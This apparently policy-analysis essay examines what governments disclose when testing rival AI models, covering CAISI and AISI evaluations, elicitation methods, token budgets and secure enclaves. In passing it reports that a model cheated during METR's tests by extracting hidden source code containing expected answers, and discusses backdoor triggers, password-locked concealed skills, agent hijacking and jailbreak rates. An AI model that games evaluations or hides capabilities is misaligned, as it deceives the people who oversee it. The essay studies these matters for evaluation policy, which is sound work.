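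The systems and languages in the tasks can point to more specific worries. If a task takes place in the control room of a waterworks, the tester may think its own waterworks are vulnerable. In November 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, put politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model went along with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Spanish and Arabic each have hundreds of millions of speakers, so any tester might have picked them, but an official in Beijing could take the choice as a sign that Washington was worried about opinion in Latin America and the Middle East.

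Gaps in a battery of tests are harder to interpret than gaps in an inspection. A tester may leave out a field because it is not worried about it, because nobody knows how to measure it, or because it runs those tests and keeps the results private. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, AISI published only on American systems until 2026. But it had privately tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, probably including Chinese ones, so the gap in its publications probably did not mean that London was uninterested in Chinese models.

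Changes to a test battery may reveal the most, because the rival can compare them with the news. If a tester adds tasks about hospital backup software two weeks after hospitals in its country lost their records, the rival learns what the investigators think went wrong. If the tester adds those tasks when no hospital has reported trouble, the rival may infer that there was an unannounced attack.

### How many bits a choice conveys

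Information theory measures how much a choice reveals in bits. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester has 40 families of tests to choose from and that three of them cover what it fears most. The number of possible sets of three is

(40 × 39 × 38) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 9,880.

A tester that runs three of 40 possible tests is choosing among 9,880 sets. If the rival thought all these sets equally likely, the choice gives it log₂ 9,880, or about 13.3, bits of information. The tester can avoid revealing which three capabilities it fears by always running all 40 tests.

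| What the rival sees | Bits conveyed about the three feared families |
|---|---|
| Only the three feared families | 13.3 |
| Only the three, but the rival already knew they were among eight on a published list | 5.8 |
| The three, mixed with seven picked at random from the other 37 | 6.4 |
| Three families drawn by lot | 0 |
| All 40 | 0 |

The tester's choice of difficulty adds to these figures. If each family has four difficulty levels and the tester picks one for each of its three families, the 64 possible combinations can convey another 6 bits.

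A rival usually has some idea of which capabilities will be tested. A choice to which it gave probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the tester will choose hacking, biology and loss of human control, and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining 9,879 sets. The expected choice then conveys only 0.15 bits, but any other choice conveys 16.6. The average is 1.8 bits, far below the 13.3 bits conveyed when all sets are equally likely. When the rival already knows what testers usually fear, requesting the usual tests reveals almost nothing, but requesting an unusual test reveals more, as an arms inspector's request to visit a dairy would.

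Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much damage it does. Revealing the name of one product in one task might harm a tester far more than revealing all three of its families.

### Testing without asking

Developers publish the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone can run it without permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model from the website Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. They never used Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see what they asked.

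In such a case, the tester reveals nothing unless it publishes, and it can decide later whether to do so. The former official who wrote for Just Security says he saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The test itself would not have alerted DeepSeek. Arms control inspectors cannot do the same, because they cannot copy a site and examine it in private.

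A closed model runs on servers that its owner controls or has approved. A tester can conceal its identity by opening an ordinary customer account, but the owner may still be able to see the tasks. Such an account also provides only the public version, with all its safeguards. For its capability tests of leading American models, CAISI used versions with some of those safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A foreign government would have to ask the owner for such a version, which would reveal who was testing and what it wanted to find out.

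Moonshot offered its next big model, Kimi K3, as a service from 16 July 2026, before publishing the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run only "a selective set" of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe.

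One plausible explanation is that the agencies did not want whoever hosted the model to see their private tasks. The main test they did run, ExploitBench, is public, so they lost nothing by exposing it. AISI had also said it would run K3 through the same tests as earlier open-weight models once the weights were out, and its staff had avoided the developers' own services when testing those models. But the agencies also used a simulated corporate network on which AISI had tested other models, so they were evidently willing to risk exposing some of their own work. They may instead have lacked time. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights, so the agencies no longer need an outside host to test the model.

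### What CAISI's tests suggest about American priorities

The US government announced many of CAISI's priorities before CAISI published a test battery. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI also had to assess how widely people in the US and abroad were adopting foreign AI, what security weaknesses it had, and whether it carried "malign foreign influence".

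CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task (agent hijacking). With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

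A Chinese official could match nearly all these subjects to CAISI's published instructions, so the choice of subjects revealed very little. The balance between them revealed slightly more. Much of the testing evaluated DeepSeek as a product, checking whether a company that adopted it would be hacked, misled or overcharged. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This suggests that Washington was at least as interested in winning customers as in measuring a threat.

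CAISI's later reports changed the mix:

| Published | Model | Hacking tests | Subjects beyond science, software and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CVE-Bench, Cybench | Cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench, Cybench | Censorship in four languages, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Abstract reasoning, cost |
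| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench | Agent hijacking, safeguards in hacking and biology |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | ExploitBench, simulated network | Hacking safeguards only |

The three reports of 2026 leave out censorship and give increasing space to hacking. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards taking control. CAISI started reporting ExploitBench scores after two American models from April 2026 showed what AISI calls some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it had seen. A reader could reasonably infer that Washington had become more worried about models that can carry out attacks and less interested in propaganda.

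The choice of tests may have more ordinary explanations. Testers have to replace benchmarks that become too easy, and GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one of the mathematics tests. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon, not CAISI, picked the browser engine, so that choice reveals nothing about any American incident. CAISI may also have kept testing for censorship without publishing the results.

CAISI also describes some of its private tests in more detail than others. In the GLM-5.2 report, it gives the number of hacking requests (30) and the kinds of activity they cover, including sabotage and evading defences. It gives neither a number nor a topic for the biology questions, and says only that the test measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right. CAISI apparently considers a list of worrying biological questions dangerous in itself.

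CAISI (2026) chose its overall battery of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. This protects it from the charge that it picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. It also reveals less about what CAISI knows, because DeepSeek could not infer from a standard battery that someone had told CAISI about a peculiarity of this model.

### What AISI measured

In July 2026 AISI reported on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that covered only hacking skills. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in fields such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. AISI also tested them on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's systems, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

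| | Short tasks: closest earlier closed model | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months before | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months before |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months before | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months before |

AISI said publicly that it wanted these numbers because the gap between closed and open-weight models is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. That gap was 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A rival learns from AISI's explanation that Britain worries about what criminals and others will do with an open-weight model, a concern AISI was content to disclose.

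AISI identified one of its simulated networks, "The Last Ones," as a corporate network but mentioned the others only as a group. If one of those imitated a hospital or a port, that choice would reveal more about what Britain fears than anything in the published results.

A joint report can hide which government chose which test, just as UNSCOM's many suppliers of intelligence could hide where a tip came from. The Kimi K3 assessment hides this poorly because AISI had already written about one of the tests, "The Last Ones", under its own name. On that test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

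Chinese institutes have tested American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has state backing, published a risk assessment of models from both countries. It covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and several ways people might lose control of AI, including models that copy themselves and agents that collude. It gave loss of control more weight than CAISI's published tests do. This emphasis is weak evidence of what the Chinese government fears, since the laboratory's researchers may be following their own interests. To test the closed American models, they had to send their tasks to servers outside their control, where the host could have kept a copy.

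### Where the comparison with inspections fails

In the 500-site example, a visit to the hidden store was strong evidence of a leak. But inspectors would almost certainly test a new Chinese model's hacking ability whether or not anyone had leaked anything, so the test leaves a 10 per cent suspicion of a leak unchanged.

Asking to test a rival's AI model for a particular capability can reveal less about the inspecting state's intelligence than asking to inspect a particular warehouse. The owner of a secret warehouse knows what is in it, so a request to inspect it makes the owner wonder who told the inspectors. But a model's owner often doesn't know what it can do until somebody tests it, and a tester can suspect without an informant that a model that writes good software might also be good at hacking it. The same tests also work on every model, whereas a tip about one warehouse is no use at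 another.

Most of the fears are also public. AI companies' safety frameworks list hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China could cover runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Tests on those subjects reveal little to Beijing beyond what is in the news.

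A tester usually risks losing the test itself, because a developer that has seen the tasks can train its next model on them, and the scores then mean little. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that unseen tasks are valuable. The model appeared to be about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. On a well-known public software test it scored 74 per cent, against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78.

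Prior exposure to the public test may explain some of that difference, but PortBench is also a harder task of a different kind. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report benchmarks on which its model scored well. Either way, the risk that a rival would train on PortBench gives CAISI a good reason to keep it off the rival's servers, apart from any need to protect intelligence sources and methods.

### Tests that could expose a secret

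The comparison works much better when the tester builds a task from secret intelligence. Suppose a foreign intelligence service once broke into a power company through an unusual combination of one maker's email server and another's control software. The service thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the victim's government has found out. That government then asks to test a closed model from the service's country, and one task combines the same two products.

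Say that one battery in 200 would include this combination by coincidence, and that a government that had discovered the break-in would include it one time in five. The service's new estimate is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.02 / 0.0245 ≈ 82 per cent.

The service can now abandon that route, change its tools and look for whatever gave it away. This is the adaptation problem that Carnegie and Carson describe. The tester could replace both products with more common ones, but the test would then no longer measure whether the model can repeat the actual attack.

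Tasks that use a software flaw the manufacturer does not know about carry a similar risk, because a government that ran such a test on a rival's servers would reveal the flaw to the rival. ExploitBench avoids this by using flaws that already have a fix, and it also gives the model the fix.

A country also takes a risk when it bases test tasks on its own weak points. If it asks whether a model can shut down one particular type of pump, it may reveal how many of those pumps it has. The Admiralty had a similar fear in 1932, that it would give away its low stocks.

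There is no public evidence that any government has made these mistakes. According to NIST, other federal agencies helped build some of CAISI's private benchmarks, which is one way secret knowledge could enter a set of tests. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers in 2026, so running the tests would not have sent the private tasks to either company.

A backdoor is the closest equivalent in an AI model to a hidden weapons store. It is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A tester has almost no chance of guessing the phrase, so if the tester sends it to a closed model, the developer can conclude that somebody leaked it, and the few people who knew it become suspects. This is about as dangerous for the informant as a request to inspect one particular room in a warehouse.

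Testers can find some odd behaviour without a tip. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Anyone might think of trying those subjects, so testing them doesn't reveal that the tester had a tip. A tester who did have a tip about a trigger could hide it among many such guesses, as inspectors can hide a visit prompted by a tip among random ones.

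### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China discussed AI risks throughout 2026, but by the end of November neither government had announced an agreement to test the other's models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations at the Beijing summit in May discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

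President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

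On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account of his prepared remarks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how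 anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Exchanging best practices would not give either side the right to test the other's models, and could mean only swapping papers that both have already published. If officials described the tests they run, each side would learn something about what the other fears. If they then agreed on a common list, requesting a test from it would reveal very little about the requesting state, but requesting any other test would attract attention.

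The incident channel may be the more sensitive part of the arrangement. A government that warns the other about a runaway agent has to describe what happened, which may reveal how it found out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But sharing an incident also makes later tests less revealing. If Washington has already told Beijing that an agent got into a hospital's network, Beijing learns almost nothing when the next set of American tests includes a hospital.

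## What elicitation methods reveal about the tester's own AI progress

Two governments can give the same tasks to the same AI model and get very different scores, because a score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, calls this "part science, part craft". It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have.

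The owner of a closed model may be able to see the tester's elicitation methods as well as the test tasks. The owner might find a technique worth copying or learn how skilled the tester is. It might also work out what the tester has come to expect from models built in the tester's own country.

### What the owner could learn at each step

A tester usually begins with the prompt, the wording of the task. The owner can read a good prompt and use it the same day. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now put it in their models' standing instructions. A clumsy prompt suggests that the tester is inexperienced, though it teaches the owner nothing about AI.

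Next, the tester gives the model tools, such as a command line, and connects it to software called a harness. The harness passes the model the result of each action and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input. It runs on the tester's machines, but the owner sees the model's inputs and outputs and can reconstruct much of the harness's design from them.

The tester can also let the model try a task many times and keep the best answer. The owner can count the attempts but can't see how the tester chooses among them, unless the tester tells the model whether each answer was right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. But confirming a right answer also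 gives the owner the solution to what may be a private task.

The computing budget, which testers often measure in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), can reveal what the tester expects. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. If a tester allows several billion tokens per attempt, the model's owner can infer that the tester thinks a model might complete a week's work. If no public model can, the tester may have seen one that is not public. AISI has had such access, since Anthropic gave it two versions of its Mythos Preview model to evaluate.

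A large token budget is weak evidence on its own, though, because the tester may just be cautious and because large budgets are affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Further training probably reveals the most. A tester can train an open-weight model privately, but to train a closed one it has to send its training examples to the owner. Even a few examples can be valuable. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, trained an open-weight model on 33 of its own successful attempts at hacking exercises, and it improved on exercises it had not seen. An owner that received a similar file would get worked solutions in a field the tester worries about.

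### How much the method changes the score

ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores on two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction.

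| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A tester with only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do moderately well. With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything at any level of effort, and for less money.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had pointed out the problem five weeks earlier, after staff looked into the poor scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In this case the owner knew a better method than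 the outside tester did, so the only thing the owner could learn from the tester's method was that it was weak.

OpenAI had good reason to explain the mistake because it wanted a high score, but a government or company hiding a dangerous capability would have good reason to stay silent and let the tester record a low one.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the broadest comparison. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks, along with compaction and up to 999 submissions per attempt. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget across the models.

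| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

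The two large gains varied widely between models, and the one in mathematics rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software partly reflect a high starting point. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software sets by about 25 per cent, according to AISI, but many testers already use more than 1 million. In medicine, by contrast, a much larger budget hardly helped. The study gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, which can overstate the performance of a model that cannot tell which of its answers is best.

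AI models do much better at hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often on tasks that would take 14 hours. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so the best models improved about 60 per cent faster over the past year when AISI measured them with the larger budget. A tester that never raises its token limit will therefore underestimate both a rival's current ability and its rate of progress.

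Wei and colleagues show how cheaply an attacker could make such gains. They started with a model that solved 58 per cent of a set of exercises on a single try, and tested five kinds of improvement, including repeated attempts, longer runs and further training. With eight hours on one advanced chip, costing less than $36, they raised its performance by more than 40 per cent relative to that baseline. The best method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions. The result comes from 36 fairly easy exercises written for high-school students, and it depends on being able to start again after a failure, which a real attacker often can't do.

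Scores can also vary enormously without any change in elicitation. METR (2026), an American research organisation, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. All three figures come from the same attempts and differ only in scoring, and METR considers none of them robust. A tester can score attempts out of the owner's sight, but if it publishes which ones it rejected, it reveals which tricks it can detect.

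### A truer reading or a better-kept secret

A tester that uses unusually good methods on a rival's closed model can measure its capabilities more accurately but may help the rival improve it, while a tester that withholds those methods may miss a dangerous capability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to change a judgement about whether it is safe.

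Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's model has a dangerous capability. Its ordinary methods would reveal the capability, if it exists, 30 per cent of the time, and its best methods 90 per cent of the time. Neither ever gives a false alarm. If the ordinary methods find nothing, the chance that the capability exists is still

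(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15 per cent.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a certain capability. If the model has it, the tester's best elicitation methods have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, and its ordinary methods have a 30 per cent chance. If the best methods find nothing, the tester's suspicion falls to about 2 per cent. Before the test, the chance that the best methods will find something the ordinary ones would miss is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 12 per cent. The tester should therefore use its best methods if finding the capability is worth more than about eight times what it loses by disclosing them. If its initial suspicion were only 2 per cent, finding the capability would have to be worth more than 80 times the loss.

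The dilemma is probably narrower in practice than these figures suggest. Astra's score rose because ARC Prize used OpenAI's own features, which told OpenAI nothing new. Most of AISI's gains came from using more tokens. AISI reports that in its tests on simulated networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill. A tester can use the owner's features and more tokens on a rival's servers and reveal little beyond its willingness to pay. It reveals more if it tells the model which answers are right, supplies training examples or uses a better harness than the owner's. Nobody outside government can say how much such private methods add, because published studies measure only the methods that researchers were willing to publish.

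How much a tester reveals also depends on the owner's help. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for outside assessors and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. A company that does this discloses some of its methods so that the tester doesn't have to rely on its own. A rival government might refuse, or might supply a guide that produces low scores. The tester could check the guide against its own best methods, but that would reveal those methods to the owner.

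A tester may use a weak method even when it has stronger ones. For one series of measurements, AISI deliberately keeps a simple harness and a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit the newest models would succeed so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. The limit also makes models easier to compare. A government with much better methods could use the same public set-up on a rival's model, and comparability would give it a plausible reason for doing so.

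It could then estimate what a larger budget would have shown. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, and AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. But an estimate based on older models may be too low, because newer ones make better use of extra tokens. Some abilities are also hard to detect at low budgets. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company's network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

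### What testing institutes publish and withhold

In 2024, the British government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* said that the institute kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The institute intended to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

AISI has since published a lot about its testing methods. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. In 2025 it added a checklist of good elicitation practice, which covers prompts, harnesses and how to avoid misleading comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues published the full prompt that encouraged models to keep trying. In its work on token budgets, AISI urged other testers to publish their token limits too, so that readers could tell a weak model from a test that stopped too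 early. However, AISI kept many of its hacking tasks private. ARC Prize similarly publishes its testing code but not all of its games.

This pattern suggests that the institutes consider their tasks more sensitive than their general methods. They may still have secret methods, since those would not appear in a public checklist. Manipulation is a different concern from losing a technological lead, because a developer that knows how a tester works might prepare its model to score well, or badly, even if it learns nothing about the tester's own AI.

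Sometimes the model owner's secrets restrict what a tester can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Two rival governments would each want such a right and have reason to use it.

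### How long a method stays secret

One objection to this caution is that methods spread quickly. Wei and colleagues published their code along with their results. Five weeks after OpenAI explained its two settings, ARC Prize was reporting scores from a harness that used the same features. American and Chinese researchers also work together, and according to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the leading foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017.

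By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, a tester gains little by saving a prompt that somebody else will publish within months. A government has more reason to protect a spy, who may stay useful for years.

Better models may also make some methods less valuable. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. A tester that had spent months building such tools would have had little left worth keeping secret.

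But the examples of rapid spread involve people who wanted their methods to spread. A company or government that keeps a technique secret may hold on to it for much longer. Some abilities have also gone unnoticed, even by the model's owner, without anyone trying to hide them. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models trained to conceal a skill until they receive a password, notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

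Skill in elicitation spreads more slowly than written instructions. AISI found in 2025 that elicitation methods often transferred poorly from one model or task to another. A rival can therefore learn less from a general paper, but more from watching a test of its own model, because the tester has adapted its methods to that model. Even a few months' advantage may matter if the technique makes a model better at hacking.

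Using a published method can still reveal what the tester expects. Everyone may know how to run a model on a billion tokens, but if a government suddenly decides to do so, that could suggest it has seen what a new model can do with that many.

### Sharing methods with a rival

Governments that want to compare results must decide how much to share about their elicitation methods. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers the same problem in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It names two dangers, "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and "unintended capabilities disclosure". Sharing a technique the other side can copy risks the first, and sharing a token budget that shows what one side's models can do risks the second.

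Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical safety work that rivals might share. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI generally, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that protocols that record what both sides already know and ways to verify claims about AI systems are the easiest to share, while infrastructure and evaluation methods are harder.

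Within evaluation, they call elicitation techniques "particularly sensitive" because a rival can use them directly to improve its own systems. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also give a rival a target. They see less risk in joint work on whether models produce false or biased content, and in sharing general testing software such as Inspect.

Testing software can itself include elicitation techniques. Inspect has features for designing prompts and giving models tools, and McFadyen and colleagues used its standard method of compaction. Sharing these techniques does little harm because they are simple and already public, but an improved version of Inspect built for two rival governments could contain newer ones. The "best practices" that Washington and Beijing have discussed exchanging would raise the same concern.

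Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, which suggests a way around some of this. Under the treaty, countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed in advance, so no country has to reveal how good its best cameras are. Rivals testing each other's models could similarly agree on a harness, a token budget and a number of attempts, and use nothing else.

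But a fixed method would become less accurate over time. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a limit that was adequate one year would hide more of a model's abilities the next. The two sides would have to keep raising the limit, and the first to ask for an increase would give the other reason to wonder what the first had seen its own models do.

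## Testing a rival's model while disclosing less

An agreed harness and token budget would hide how skilled a tester is, but the owner of a closed model could still read the tester's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs to know something that the other wants to hide. The tester wants to hide its questions, methods and scoring, while the owner wants to hide the model's parameters and design. The owner also wants proof that the tester is keeping within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the tests being run.

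Outside testers usually send their questions to the owner's servers. Some developers promise not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could check. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering, and let their emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

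### Arrangements that need no special hardware

The two sides could agree on a broad set of tests in advance and run all of them every time. The model's owner then cannot tell which tests the tester cares about, as in the example with 40 families of tests. But the owner can still read the questions and train its next model on them.

In a second arrangement, both sides contribute tasks to a pool and a lottery chooses among them. Neither side needs to trust the other to run it. Each picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the number but would not match a different one. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks are chosen. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes this kind of cryptographic commitment.

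In a pool with only two contributors, each can identify the other's tasks by excluding its own. They could reduce this problem by publishing only hashes of the tasks and revealing each task only when the lottery picks it. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tasks and the lottery picks 100. If five tasks cover the capability that the tester fears, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is picked. With 20 such tasks the chance rises to 88 per cent, but the model's owner will probably see about two of them and may notice the pattern. There is no public sign that rival governments have built such a pool.

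Friendly governments have shared test tasks with each other. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three AI agents on the same 12 everyday tasks to see whether the agents leaked private data, and each institute built its own testing software. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. The exercise shows that two institutes can run the same tests without sharing software, but these two had no reason to hide the tasks from each other.

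A neutral third party could also run the test, see everything, and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control. The third party would have to run the model on its own machines, since otherwise the model's owner would see the questions. It could hide which government had asked them only if several governments might have asked them. The same limit applied to hiding which government had supplied intelligence to UNSCOM.

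Finally, each state could test its own model under a shared protocol. Neither model would leave its country, but each state would have to give its rival the test questions and trust the answers it got back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a variant for models already in use. One country writes a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs for banned content. The other runs it and sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted", and an isolated multinational committee might examine the flagged cases. The country running the program would want to inspect it first, to make sure it sent nothing but these results, and could learn from the program what its rival was looking for.

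### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) use one to hide a tester's questions from the model's owner and the model from the tester.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each party can then find out what code the enclave is running, a process called attestation:

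1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
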